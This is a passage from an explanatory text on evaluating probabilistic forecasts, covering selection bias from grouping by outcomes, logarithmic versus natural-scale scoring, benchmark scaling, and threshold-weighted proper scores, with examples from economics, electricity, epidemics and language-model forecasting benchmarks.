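The same reversal appears in real forecasts. Lerch and colleagues compared four models of quarterly US economic growth and inflation from 1985 to mid-2011. Two are autoregressions, which predict a series from its own past. One assumes constant volatility, and the other allows volatility and coefficients to change over time. The table shows average CRPS, and its "extreme" quarters are those with growth below 0.1% or inflation above 0.98%, about 10% of quarters in each case.

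| Forecast | Constant, all quarters | Changing, all quarters | Constant, extreme quarters | Changing, extreme quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, one quarter ahead | 0.330 | 0.292 | 0.654 | 0.659 |
| Growth, four quarters ahead | 0.359 | 0.329 | 0.870 | 0.970 |
| Inflation, one quarter ahead | 0.167 | 0.143 | 0.214 | 0.236 |
| Inflation, four quarters ahead | 0.187 | 0.156 | 0.157 | 0.179 |

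The model with changing volatility was better in all four rows over the whole period but worse in all four on the extreme quarters. The constant-volatility models generally had wider intervals, which helps when an outcome is far from the center of the forecast. A third model, a vector autoregression with constant volatility, had the lowest CRPS on the high-inflation quarters but was worse than the other two over all quarters.

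Each extreme group has only about eleven quarters, and the difference for growth one quarter ahead is tiny. Nobody knows the true distribution of growth either, so the example can't prove that the overall ranking is right. But on the high-inflation quarters, all four models seemed to predict inflation better four quarters ahead than one quarter ahead, which is hard to explain as skill.

Judging people by extreme outcomes has similar results. Lerch and colleagues cite Denrell and Fang (2010), who found that the economic forecasters in the Wall Street Journal's survey who did best on extreme outcomes tended to do worse overall.

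### Electricity peaks picked by the outcome

Recent studies still report results for peaks picked in this way. *Probabilistic Low-Voltage Peak Load Forecasting with Time Series Foundation Models* (Kaas, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tests nine models on 200 German feeders, the local lines that each supply a few dozen homes. The models forecast the load for every quarter-hour of the next four days. The paper reports scores for all the forecasts and also for observed peaks alone, when the hourly average load was above 40% of the feeder's maximum. It treats consumption peaks separately from feed-in peaks, when solar panels send power back to the grid.

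The 90% intervals of Chronos-2, the best model overall, contained 89.8% of all outcomes at the median feeder, but only 78.7% at consumption peaks and 86.0% at feed-in peaks. Every model had lower coverage at observed peaks.

A rough calculation suggests that even a perfect forecaster could show this drop at consumption peaks. Chronos-2's central forecasts explained 57% of the variance in load, and consumption peaks made up 16% of the time. If everything followed a normal distribution and no forecast could explain more than 57% of the variance, correct 90% intervals would contain about 79% of outcomes at observed consumption peaks, which matches Chronos-2's result. The close match is partly luck, since the same calculation gives about 53% for feed-in peaks, far below the actual 86%. That gap probably arose because weather data made solar output much easier to predict than load in general.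 Even so, the 11-point drop at consumption peaks is not evidence that Chronos-2 is miscalibrated there.

Choosing the peaks by their observed values also changed the models' ranking. The next table compares two models trained on the feeders' data, XGBoost+ and TorchMLP, and two foundation models, Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS. All figures are in kilowatts.

| Model | Width of 90% interval, all times | Pinball loss, all times | Pinball loss, consumption peaks |
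|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost+ | 13.7 | 0.622 | 1.384 |
| TorchMLP | 22.8 | 0.724 | 1.345 |
| Chronos-2 | 16.3 | 0.555 | 1.091 |
| TabPFN-TS | 18.9 | 0.577 | 1.042 |

In both pairs, the model with wider intervals had higher loss overall but lower loss at observed peaks. These figures can't show whether the wider-interval models are better at peaks or only benefit from the selection, as the extremist did.

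Kaas and colleagues acknowledge that scoring only observed peaks doesn't penalize a model for predicting peaks that never come. Their main metric does, because it measures both the share of real peaks that a model predicted (recall) and the share of its predicted peaks that were real (precision). When they used Chronos-2's 95% quantile to predict consumption peaks, recall was 98% but precision was only 38%. With its central forecast, recall was 72% and precision was 79%. A model that always predicted a peak would have a recall of 100% but a precision of only about 16%.

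### High traffic demand

In *When Better Traffic Forecasts Fail to Improve Signal Control*, Long, Lei and colleagues (2026) forecast the number of vehicles entering a network of nine junctions in Xuancheng, China, for each of the next 15 minutes. Over seven test days, their 90% intervals contained 90.7% of all outcomes, but only 75.7% of those in minutes when demand turned out to be above the 90th percentile of an earlier period.

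Among the highest tenth of outcomes, the coverage of correct intervals depends on how predictable demand is. If demand were completely unpredictable, the correct interval would be the same every minute, and 5% of outcomes would lie above it. These would all be among the highest tenth, so coverage there would be exactly 50%. If demand were almost perfectly predictable, coverage there would be close to 90%. The 75.7% coverage lies between the two, so it is compatible with correct intervals.

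Long and colleagues acknowledge that a traffic controller making a decision can't know which cases will fall in this group. They use the figure to locate errors in the tail and make no claim about conditional coverage. To check reliability at high demand, they recommend grouping by what is known at the time, such as the current queue or the predicted load.

### Language models and large numbers

The same question arises for AI models that answer forecasting questions in words. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked 11 language models 1,000 questions with numerical answers that became known between September 2025 and January 2026, such as the size of the 2025 silver supply deficit. In the main test, the models could search older news articles before giving a 90% interval.

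No model came close to 90% coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best with 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 with 76.4% and GPT-5.4 with 75.3%, and DeepSeek v3.2 was the worst with 61.5%. With 1,000 questions, the standard error is only 1 to 2 percentage points, so chance can't explain the shortfall. Sorting by outcome can't explain it either, because these figures include every question. (A weaker kind of selection may remain. The questions came from news articles about the outcomes, and surprising numbers are more likely to make the news.)

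Coverage also fell as the true answer grew, from above 80% for most models when the answer was between 1 and 10 to below 65% for most when it was above 100,000. Qin and Andriushchenko conclude that the models have trouble with scale. But they grouped the questions by the true answer, so the group with the largest answers includes more cases where the answer was higher than expected.

This selection probably explains only part of the decline. A model can know in advance that a country's population will be a much larger number than an interest rate. Suppose forecasters can predict 90% of the variance in the logarithms of the answers. For answers two standard deviations above the average, the coverage of correct 90% intervals would fall to 85%. For an overconfident model whose intervals cover 75% of answers on average, it would fall to 68%. Selection should also lower coverage for the smallest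 answers, but Qin and Andriushchenko report a consistent decline from small answers to large ones. They could determine how much selection contributes by grouping the questions by the median each model predicted.

Dividing by the true value causes a similar problem in another of their results. They found that, relative to the true value, the models' intervals were wider when the errors were larger, and they took this as a sign that the models adjust their intervals to the difficulty of the question. But a model that answers "50 to 150" every time can show the same pattern. If the true value is 100, the relative width is 1 and the relative error of the midpoint is 0. If the true value is 25, the relative width is 4 and the relative error is 3.

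The comparison by number of searches is safer, because each model decides how often to search before anyone knows the answer. Coverage was about 86% after one search step and 65% after five. This suggests the models don't widen their intervals enough on hard questions, although some of the difference may come from weaker models searching more often.

### Results for newer models

More recent models have done better on a narrower task. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave six language models the published plans of economic experiments and asked them to predict the results. The sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers, and each model answered only questions whose results came out after its training data ended. The 80% intervals of five models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, covered between 74.7% and 82.9% of results, while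 those of the oldest model, GPT-5.1, covered 65.3%.

GPT-5.1 was tested in both studies, and its coverage was about 15 points too low in each. In QuantSightBench, its 90% intervals covered 74.6% of outcomes. The similar shortfall suggests that the newer models' better coverage isn't just due to easier questions. The evidence is limited because GPT-6 Astra's sample comes from only 21 papers, and results from the same paper tend to share errors.

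Vivalt also grouped the results by forecast size, which avoids the selection effect. Larger forecasts went with larger effects, and the slope of the best-fitting line was between 0.86 and 0.90 for the three newest models. A slope below 1 means that the differences between their forecasts were slightly too large. Wider intervals also went with larger errors. The models set these widths before the results were known, so this pattern is better evidence that they can identify hard questions than a comparison that divides the widths by the true value.

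Other AI forecasts remain overconfident. In *Predictive Credit* (2026), which tests forecasts of experimental results, 80% intervals covered only 46% to 54% of outcomes on one collection of machine-learning data. Coverage was 24% to 31% on a subset picked afterwards for larger outcomes. This lower coverage reflects both overconfidence and the selection, so it doesn't show how much worse the forecasts are when a large effect is predictable.

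### Which groups are safe?

A group is safe if we could have decided whether a forecast belongs to it at the time of issue. There are many ways to form such groups:

- by the forecast itself, such as the predicted quantile, the median or the width of the interval
- by the calendar, such as the season, the hour or a public holiday
- by anything else known in advance, such as the forecast temperature, the latest case count or how far ahead the forecast is.

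*Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) groups populations by their fertility rate when the forecast starts. Among populations that started with moderately low fertility, the coverage of one model's 80% intervals fell to about 63% in the last five years of the forecast. This grouping doesn't use the outcomes, so selecting on them can't explain the low coverage.

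Forecasts made several days ahead should be grouped only by what was known when they were issued. If the utility forecasts Thursday's demand on Monday, it can safely group its forecasts by Monday morning's demand but not by Wednesday's, because a heatwave that arrives on Tuesday would raise demand on both Wednesday and Thursday. Grouping by epidemic phase has the same problem, because nobody can be sure that a week was the peak until cases have fallen.

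Safe groups can still mislead if someone chooses them after seeing the errors, so it is best to choose them before looking at the results or to test them on new data.

### What outcome-based groups are still good for

A utility still needs to examine its errors on the days with the highest demand, because they show how large the shortages were and what they cost, whether or not anyone could have predicted them. These errors can also suggest causes to investigate. If most of the misses came on humid evenings, the utility can test whether its forecasts are too low across all evenings with high forecast humidity, including those when demand was ordinary.

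Outcome-based groups can even be part of a valid test, if we compare the result with what correct forecasts would produce. When the full forecast distributions are available, this takes four steps:

1. Draw an artificial outcome from each day's forecast distribution.
2. Pick the artificial outcomes above the same threshold as in the real data.
3. Calculate the share of them that exceed the 90% quantile.
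4. Repeat this 1,000 times and check whether the real share lies within the range of the artificial ones.

For the informed forecaster, the artificial shares would center on 52%. Over several hundred high outcomes, a real share of about 52% would not suggest a fault, but a share of 80% would be strong evidence against her forecasts. As with consistency bands, the artificial outcomes need the same dependence between days as the real ones.

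## Why do errors at peaks and troughs count unequally?

An error at a peak usually adds more to the average pinball loss than an error at a trough, because the loss has the same unit as the outcome. Errors can also have worse consequences at some levels than at others. For example, a missing megawatt matters more when every power station is already running. An error's weight in the score may have little to do with its consequences.

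### Losses in the units of the outcome

Suppose the median forecast of weekly cases is 800 and the outcome is 1,000. Pinball loss at the median is half the distance between the forecast and the outcome, which is 100. If the forecast is 8 and the outcome is 10, the loss is 1, although both forecasts are 20% too low.

Suppose a region has 1,000 cases a week for ten weeks of the year and 10 a week for the other 42, and every median forecast is 20% too low. The losses sum to 1,042, of which the ten peak weeks contribute 1,000. Raising the ten peak forecasts from 800 to 810 would improve the average more than making the other 42 perfect. An average of unscaled losses therefore mostly measures accuracy at peaks and, if it covers several series, accuracy on the largest ones.

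Taking logarithms removes this difference. The natural logarithms of 1,000 and 800 differ by 0.22, as do those of 10 and 8, so both errors have a loss of 0.11. Pinball loss is then calculated from the logarithms of the forecast and the outcome. An outcome below the forecast stays below it, so coverage doesn't change, and reporting the true quantile still gives the lowest expected loss.

### What a logarithmic score measures

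In *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) recommend scoring epidemic forecasts on a logarithmic scale as well as on the natural scale of cases or deaths. A logarithmic error is roughly a relative error. It is closest to the error divided by the average of the forecast and the outcome, which is 200/900 or 22% in the example. The two stay close even when the forecast is two or three times too high or too low.

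Scoring on the logarithmic scale also measures how well the forecaster predicted the growth rate. Suppose there are 1,000 cases now and they grow at a continuous rate of 0.3 per week, reaching 3,320 in four weeks. A forecaster who expects a rate of 0.2 predicts 2,226 cases, and one who expects 0.4 predicts 4,953. Both are wrong by 0.1, but on the natural scale the low forecast has a loss of 547 and the high one 816. On the logarithmic scale both have a loss of 0.2, which is half of the 0.1 error in the growth rate multiplied by four weeks.

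Taking logarithms can also make expected scores similar in easy and hard periods. The expected CRPS of a perfect forecast with a normal distribution is σ/√π, where σ is the standard deviation. If σ is a fifth of the expected number of cases, the expected CRPS is 113 when the forecaster expects 1,000 cases and 1,128 when she expects 10,000. On the logarithmic scale, it is about 0.11 for both.

If cases occur independently at a known rate, σ grows only with the square root of the mean, so taking logarithms overcorrects. On the log scale, the expected score of a perfect forecast is about 0.056 at a mean of 100 and 0.0056 at a mean of 10,000. Taking square roots instead would equalise the two scores.

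### The European COVID-19 forecasts

Bosse and colleagues compared the two scales on forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths that seven models submitted to the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub. The forecasts covered 32 locations from March 2021 to December 2022. On the natural scale, the WIS for two-week-ahead forecasts was about 7.5 times as high when predicted cases were ten times as high. On the logarithmic scale, the WIS fell slightly as predicted cases rose. Taking square roots equalised the scores less than taking logarithms. The expected WIS still differed by a factor of more than ten between predictions of 10 and 100,000 cases, compared with about two for logarithms.

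For a single outcome, models mostly ranked in the same order on both scales. The rankings differed considerably between scales once Bosse and colleagues averaged scores over many weeks and locations, because each scale gives most weight to different weeks and locations. The hub's ensemble ranked first on both. The ILM-EKF model, which often predicted too many cases, did better on the logarithmic scale, while the hub's baseline did worse.

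The scales also differ in how they penalize two common failures: predicting a continued rise when cases are already falling, and missing the start of a wave. The table gives an invented example of each.

| Failure | Median forecast | Outcome | Loss, natural scale | Loss, logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overshooting a peak | 15,000 | 10,000 | 2,500 | 0.20 |
| Missing an upswing | 100 | 200 | 50 | 0.35 |

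The penalty for overshooting is fifty times the penalty for missing the upswing on the natural scale, but only a little over half of it on the logarithmic scale. In Germany, too, the ensemble's forecasts that missed the downturn around a peak in May 2022 added a lot to its score on the natural scale, while those that missed an upswing in July 2021 added little. Over the whole data set, the penalties for the two failures were more equal on the logarithmic scale, and slightly higher for forecasting too low.

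These results exclude about 13% of the observations, which Bosse and colleagues removed as anomalies. They also removed a few wildly wrong forecasts, less than 0.2% of each model's total, that would have dominated the averages.

Changing the scale mattered less for influenza in the United States. Mathis and colleagues found the same five best models on both scales in each of two seasons. But in 2022–23, changing the scale moved the relative WIS of one model, JHU_IDD-CovidSP, from 1.88, the worst of any model, to 0.82, where the baseline scores 1. Its forecasts were probably reasonable in relative terms most of the time, but with some very large errors when admissions were high.

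### Zeros, small counts and hospital beds

The logarithm of zero is undefined, so forecasters add a constant to every forecast and outcome before taking logarithms. Bosse and colleagues added 1. The choice of constant matters little for numbers more than five times the constant, but a lot for smaller ones. The next table compares a forecast of 2 cases when there were none with a forecast of 800 cases when there were 1,000.

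| Constant added | Loss, 2 forecast and 0 observed | Loss, 800 forecast and 1,000 observed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3.80 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

With a constant of 0.001, the penalty for an error of two cases is 34 times the penalty for an error of 200. In the European data, this constant gave the smallest locations the most weight. A very large constant has the opposite effect and restores the weights of the natural scale.

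Even with a constant of 1, small counts can have too much influence. An interval from 0 to 20 cases is narrow on the natural scale but very wide on the logarithmic scale. The European baseline's score got worse because it often assigned a substantial probability to zero.

The strongest objection to scoring relative errors is that a hospital's workload depends on the absolute number of patients. A forecast that is 200 admissions too low may leave a region 200 beds short, while one that is 2 too low can hardly cause trouble. Bracher and colleagues therefore see it as an advantage that the WIS gives more weight to places with many cases. But missing an upswing from low numbers can deprive a health agency of weeks of preparation. Bosse and colleagues suggest reporting scores on both scales, or combining them with weights that forecast users choose.

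Anyone using logarithms has to apply them to the forecasts and observations before computing the score. In a simulation by Bosse and colleagues, taking the logarithm of the CRPS afterwards rewarded overconfidence, because the forecast with the best score had a spread that was 10% too small.

### Dividing by a total or by a naive forecast's error

Many benchmarks divide the loss by some measure of size instead. Whether this makes peaks and troughs count equally depends on what the divisor varies with.

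In this example, a large region has 10,000 cases at its peak and 1,000 in its trough, a small region has 100 and 10, and every median forecast is 20% too low. The table shows how much each of the four errors contributes to the total loss, assuming that the large region is 100 times the small one in population, total cases and past errors.

| Scaling | Large region, peak | Large region, trough | Small region, peak | Small region, trough |
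|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 9% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Total of all regions | 90% | 9% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Square root | 69% | 22% | 7% | 2% |
| Population | 45% | 5% | 45% | 5% |
| Region's own total | 45% | 5% | 45% | 5% |
| Region's past naive error | 45% | 5% | 45% | 5% |
| Logarithm | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The weighted quantile loss adds up the losses over all series and time steps in a data set and divides by the sum of the outcomes' absolute values. Despite the loss's name, this division changes the unit but not the relative weights of the errors. *$t_0$* (2026), which introduces an AI forecasting model, explains that the GIFT-Eval benchmark uses this loss. GIFT-Eval then divides the result by the score of a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same point in the previous season, and takes the geometric mean over 97 tasks. This stops large data sets from dominating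 small ones, but within a data set, large series and peaks still count most. *It's TIME* (2026) also divides by the seasonal naive forecast's score, either for each task or for each variable. Doing it for each variable equalises the variables but leaves peaks dominant within each one.

Dividing by population similarly makes places of different sizes count equally. Kennedy and colleagues scored English hospital forecasts per head, and this score rose until the influenza peak and then fell.

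The M5 competition of 2020 scaled each series by its own past. As Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2022) report in *The M5 uncertainty competition*, entrants forecast the distributions of 42,840 series of Walmart sales. *Scalable Probabilistic Forecasting in Retail with Gradient Boosted Trees* (2023) gives the formula for each series and quantile level:

scaled pinball loss = (average pinball loss over the forecast period) / (average absolute change from one day to the next in past sales).

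The denominator is the average error of a naive forecast that repeats the last value. If a product's sales change by 5 units a day on average, a loss of 10 units becomes a scaled loss of 2. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) use a similar loss in *fev-bench*, a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, but they divide by the past error of the seasonal naive forecast. They chose this loss because it balances the contributions of large and small series.

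This scaling works poorly for series that rarely change. If past sales were the same every day, the denominator is zero and the loss is undefined. If a region's cases barely changed for a year and then surge, the denominator is tiny and errors during the surge can dominate the average. AutoGluon's *Forecasting Time Series*, the manual of a forecasting program, therefore recommends the weighted quantile loss for series with many zeros, and for users who care more about series with large values.

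*WhatIf-Bench* (2026) divides by the total of each series over the forecast period. This equalises series too, but the total depends on the outcome, which can reward forecasters for reporting a quantile they don't believe. Suppose sales tomorrow are equally likely to be 100, 200 or 300. The median is 200, but if we divide each loss by the outcome, a forecast of 100 has a lower expected loss (0.19) than a forecast of 200 (0.22). This incentive is weaker over a long forecast period, because the total varies less, and dividing by past values avoids it altogether.

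For errors at peaks and troughs within a series to count equally, the divisor has to rise and fall with the series. Bosse and colleagues suggest dividing forecasts and outcomes by the last value observed before the forecast, which turns the forecasts into forecasts of growth.

### The price of letting a few series dominate

The M5 competition also had a contest for single-number forecasts. Its organisers scaled the errors and then weighted each series by its recent sales in dollars. This restored some of the influence of large series, which makes sense for a retailer, but it also made the results less reliable.

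In *A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition*, Hewamalage, Montero-Manso and colleagues (2021) randomly split the products into two halves 76 times and compared how the methods ranked in each half. For the top five methods, the average correlation between the two rankings was only 0.29 with the official measure, a dollar-weighted squared error. It was 0.58 without the dollar weights and 0.60 for plain absolute errors in dollars. Even with more than 15,000 product series in each half, the ranking depends on only a few errors when a few series carry most of the weight. An average dominated by two or three peaks also depends on only a few errors.

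### Scale in the training of AI models

Scale affects training as well as scoring. In *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models*, Stepka, Potosnak and colleagues (2026) studied models trained on many series at once, which usually rescale each stretch of past data before processing it. If developers then convert the forecasts back to the original units before calculating pinball loss, a series with ten times the spread has ten times the influence on what the model learns, or a hundred times with squared error.

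Stepka and colleagues surveyed 24 foundation models and could classify 21 by how they calculated the loss. Of these, 14 calculated it in the original units. The researchers then trained four model designs with the loss calculated either in the original units or on rescaled data. Rescaling reduced the error in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 18.8% on GIFT-Eval. However, they measured the error relative to that of a naive forecast on each series' past data, which gives small series as much weight as large ones. The comparison therefore favors training that also weights them equally, and a user who cares mainly about the largest series may gain less.

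The divisor comes from the data just before each forecast, so rescaling also reduces the influence of volatile periods within a series. That may be a disadvantage for a utility that needs good forecasts in heatwaves.

### Costs that depend on the level

The newsvendor's cost ratio accounts for costs that depend on the direction of the error, but costs can also depend on the level of the series. Pinball loss applies the same penalty to each megawatt of shortfall in a heatwave as on a mild Sunday.

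On a mild Sunday, a utility that runs short can start another generator or buy power from a neighbor. In a heatwave, there may be no power to buy, in which case it has to cut off customers. Suppose a megawatt-hour of idle capacity always costs $10, while a megawatt-hour of shortage costs $40 on an ordinary day and $990 in a heatwave. The best quantile to prepare for is then 80% on ordinary days and 99% in heatwaves.

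If both costs were ten times as high in a heatwave, the best quantile would be 80% every day, but errors in heatwaves would matter ten times as much. A score for this utility would have to give heatwave days more weight without changing the quantile level.

Ordering too much can be worse than ordering too little, even at a peak. A shop that runs out during a promotion annoys its customers, but unsold promotional stock may sit on the shelves for months. The shop might therefore aim for a lower quantile during promotions than at other times.

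Neither the natural nor the logarithmic scale may match such costs. Suppose a hospital ward has 100 beds and uses the median forecast:

| Forecast patients | Actual patients | Loss, natural scale | Loss, logarithmic scale | Patients without a bed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 10 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 90 | 110 | 10 | 0.10 | 10 |

The two errors are equal on the natural scale, and the harmless one is larger on the logarithmic scale. The harm depends on whether the number of patients passes 100, which neither scale measures. Forecasting too high is also harmful, because it leaves staff idle beside empty beds.

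### When supplies are limited

Gerding, Reich and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules*, built a score from a decision of this kind. An agency divides a fixed supply, such as ventilators, among several places so that each has the same forecast chance of running short, which minimises the expected shortage. The score is the shortage that perfect foresight would have avoided. Honest forecasts have the best expected score, because the agency acts on the forecast before anyone knows the outcome.

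In one of their examples, an agency divides its supply between two places. The forecast need is four times as high in the second place as in the first, but the actual needs are 1 and 10 units. With 10 units, the agency sends 2 and 8. The second place is 2 units short, but a shortage of 1 was unavoidable, so the score is 1. With 5 units, it sends 1 and 4. The shortage is 6, but no division could have reduced it, so the score is 0. With 20 units, both places get enough, and the score is again 0. The forecast error therefore matters most when supply is close to need.

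Gerding and colleagues applied the allocation score to two-week-ahead forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions in the United States during the first Omicron wave, assuming a hypothetical supply for 15,000 patients. The mean WIS tended to rise and fall with admissions and was highest just after the peak. Allocation scores were generally highest when admissions were near 15,000, in late December as admissions rose and in late January as they fell. At the peak, need was so far above supply that a large shortage would have occurred however well the agency divided the supply.

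The two scores could rank models very differently. For 3 January 2022, the model JHUAPL-Bucky had the second-best WIS of ten models but the third-worst allocation score. CU-select had the best allocation score even though its forecasts were too low, because it predicted fairly well which states would need more than others. Over 13 weeks, the two scores' rankings were broadly similar, and the hub's ensemble had the best allocation score. But no individual team's model did better than dividing the supply among states in proportion to population.

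The allocation score suits only an agency with a fixed supply. Doubling every forecast in the two-place example would leave the division of supply and the score unchanged, so the score doesn't measure whether the forecast quantiles are too high, which a hospital would need to know when deciding how many beds to open.

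## How can a score stress peaks without rewarding exaggeration?

Suppose a utility wants its forecasters to take special care over demand above 900 megawatts. Tripling the pinball loss whenever demand exceeds 900 would reward exaggeration. If demand has a 10% chance of doing so, a forecaster asked for the 90% quantile would minimize their expected loss by reporting the true 96% quantile.

### Why weighting by the outcome fails

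Without extra weights, the best report for the 90% quantile leaves 10% of the probability above it. With extra weights, the best report leaves 10% of the total weight above it. Suppose a forecaster's honest 90% quantile is 900 megawatts, and outcomes above 900 count three times. Outcomes up to 900 then have a weight of 0.9 and outcomes above 900 have a weight of 0.3, for a total of 1.2. The best report leaves a weight of 0.12 above it, which corresponds to a probability of 4%. If demand is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 100 megawatts, the forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting 947 megawatts instead of 900.

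Gneiting proved the general rule in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009). If the weight depends on the outcome, the best forecast to report is the quantile of a different distribution, obtained by multiplying the original density by the weight and rescaling.

With a triple weight, the size of the distortion depends on how likely demand is to top 900:

| Chance of demand above 900 | True level of the best report for the 90% quantile |
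|---|---|
| 0% | 90% |
| 1% | 91.8% |
| 3.6% | 96.4% |
| 10% | 96% |
| 50% | 93.3% |
| 100% | 90% |

The distortion is largest when a peak is possible but unlikely. It varies from day to day, so the utility can't undo it by relabeling all the forecasts as 96% quantiles. A larger weight makes the distortion worse, and scoring only the days above 900 leads to the forecaster's dilemma.

### Weights fixed in advance

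The utility can safely triple the loss on every day with a forecast temperature above 35°C. On such a day, all possible outcomes have the same weight, so the 90% quantile is still the best report. The same is true of weights for weekdays, summer months or announced sales events. Tripling the loss on hot days suits a utility for which shortages and idle capacity both cost more in heatwaves.

However, the weight must not depend on the forecaster's own report. If the loss triples for any forecast above 900, a forecaster who believes the quantile is 905 should report 900, because this barely changes her unweighted expected loss and avoids the triple weight.

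Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, illustrates how easily such rules go wrong. A weather agency has a cheap automated system, A, and a more expensive one, B, whose maintainers see A's forecast before issuing their own. The agency will shut B down unless it proves significantly better at forecasting heavy rain, and it needs a rule for choosing the hours to compare:

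- If it compares the hours with at least 20 mm of observed rain, B should always forecast as if heavy rain were certain.
- If it compares the hours when either system forecast at least 20 mm, B should raise its forecast to 20 whenever it expects 20 to score better than A's forecast.
- If it compares the hours when A forecast at least 20 mm, B can't influence the choice. But A's developers can cap their forecasts at 19.9 mm, and then there is nothing to compare.

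A third party's temperature forecast avoids these problems. Weights fixed in advance still depend on whether a peak seemed likely, so an unexpected surge in demand on a mild day gets no extra weight.

### The proper scores for a quantile

To stress high values on any day, we can change how the score measures distance. Apart from technical exceptions, the scores that are consistent for the τ quantile all have the form

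S(x, y) = (1{y ≤ x} − τ) × (g(x) − g(y)),

where x is the forecast, y is the outcome, 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the outcome is at or below the forecast and 0 otherwise, and g is any function that never decreases. Ordinary pinball loss has g(z) = z, and scoring on the logarithmic scale has g(z) = log z.

These scores apply g to the forecast and the outcome, then calculate the pinball loss. Since g never decreases, it doesn't reverse the order of any two values, so it maps the τ quantile of demand to the τ quantile of the transformed demand. The forecaster therefore has no reason to report anything other than the τ quantile of demand.

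To stress demand above 900, the utility can use g(z) = max(z, 900), which replaces every value below 900 with 900. Only the part of an error above 900 then counts. The last column of the table uses g(z) = z + 2 × max(z, 900), which gives the part of an error above 900 three times the weight of the part below. All losses are for the 90% quantile.

| Forecast | Outcome | Pinball loss | Only above 900 | Triple above 900 |
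|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 1,000 | 180 | 90 | 360 |
| 1,100 | 600 | 50 | 20 | 90 |
| 950 | 1,000 | 45 | 45 | 135 |
| 700 | 500 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

In the first row, the forecast of 800 counts as 900, so the loss is 0.9 × 100 = 90. In the second row, a false alarm, the outcome of 600 counts as 900, so the loss is 0.1 × 200 = 20. A forecaster who predicts 1,100 every day therefore incurs a loss on every ordinary day, whereas a score based only on observed peaks would leave those days out.

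If the score uses max(z, 900) alone and the true quantile is 700, reports of 300, 700 and 900 have the same expected loss, so the forecaster has no incentive to be careful on ordinary days. The function in the last column keeps that incentive and provides a version of the tripling the utility wanted that doesn't reward exaggeration.

A flat stretch in g is reasonable where errors do no harm. For the previous section's 100-bed hospital ward, g(z) = max(z, 100) ignores the difference between 40 and 60 patients but counts the part of the difference between 90 and 110 that lies above 100.

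### Threshold weighting for whole distributions

The same idea works for full forecast distributions. The CRPS adds up squared errors over all thresholds z, and the threshold-weighted CRPS gives each threshold a weight w(z):

twCRPS = ∫ w(z) × (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

The threshold-weighted CRPS sets its weights by threshold, not by outcome, so it includes every day and remains proper. *Weighted scoringRules* (2023), which introduces software for such scores, traces it to work by Matheson and Winkler in 1976 and by Gneiting and Ranjan in 2011.

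Suppose w is 1 above 900 and 0 below. One forecaster spreads her probability evenly between 800 and 1,000, and another rules out anything above 900. If demand is 600, the first scores 8.3 and the second scores 0. If demand is 1,000, they score 58.3 and 100. Lower scores are better, so the first forecaster does slightly worse after each false warning but much better when the peak comes.

An agency that collects quantiles rather than full distributions can do the same with the WIS. It replaces every predicted quantile and every outcome below 900 with 900, then calculates the score as usual.

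Threshold weighting corrects the ranking in the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, in which the extremist, who adds 2.5 to every forecast, did best on the highest 5% of outcomes. With all the weight on thresholds above 1.64, the level that 5% of outcomes exceed, the perfect forecaster has the lowest score at 0.018, followed by the unconditional forecaster at 0.019 and the extremist at 0.575. The first two are close because an outcome above 1.64 is rare and hard to foresee. With weights that rise gradually around 1.64, the perfect forecaster scores 0.053 and the unconditional one 0.062.

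The method also changes the results for US growth and inflation. When Lerch and colleagues scored only the extreme quarters, the autoregression with constant volatility beat the one with changing volatility in all four comparisons. When they scored every quarter with the weight on low growth or high inflation, the model with changing volatility won all four. For inflation four quarters ahead, its score was 0.018, compared with 0.032 for the constant-volatility model.

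Another version of the CRPS weights quantile levels instead of thresholds, for example by counting only the levels above 90%. This stresses the upper end of every forecast, on mild days as much as in heatwaves, so it doesn't stress peaks in particular. It suits a user who cares about unpleasant surprises at any level of demand.

### Splitting a score by range

The functions max(z, 900) and min(z, 900) add up to z + 900, so the scores they define add up to ordinary pinball loss. In the first row of the table above, the loss of 180 splits into 90 from below 900 and 90 from above. Taggart generalises this to any number of ranges. Each range j has a weight χ_j(z) between 0 and 1, and the weights sum to 1 at every z. The range's part of the score uses the function

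g_j(u) = ∫ χ_j(z) g′(z) dz, integrated from any fixed starting point up to u.

Each part is itself a consistent score. The weights can also change gradually, so that forecasts of 899 and 901 get similar treatment.

An overall score can hide large differences in accuracy between ranges of outcomes. Taggart simulated 10,000 forecasts of a mean from two systems. System A had smaller errors for outcomes below 10, and system B had smaller errors for outcomes above 10.

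| Mean squared error | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 4.14 | 4.02 |
| Part below 10 | 0.61 | 2.65 |
| Part above 10 | 3.53 | 1.36 |

The difference in the total is not statistically significant, but the differences in both parts are. Someone with both systems could use A when both forecasts are below 10 and B when both are above. This rule depends only on the forecasts, so it works in real time.

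Taggart also compared two Australian Bureau of Meteorology systems, BoM and OCF, on daily rainfall in Sydney from July 2018 to June 2020. The weight for heavy rain rose from 0 at 35.8 mm to 1 at 42.2 mm. On the heavy-rain part of the score, BoM was better than OCF for 90% quantile forecasts one and two days ahead, but worse for 25% quantile forecasts one day ahead. Daily rainfall exceeds 35.8 mm about 12 times a year on average, so two years of data are weak evidence for either result.

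### Murphy diagrams

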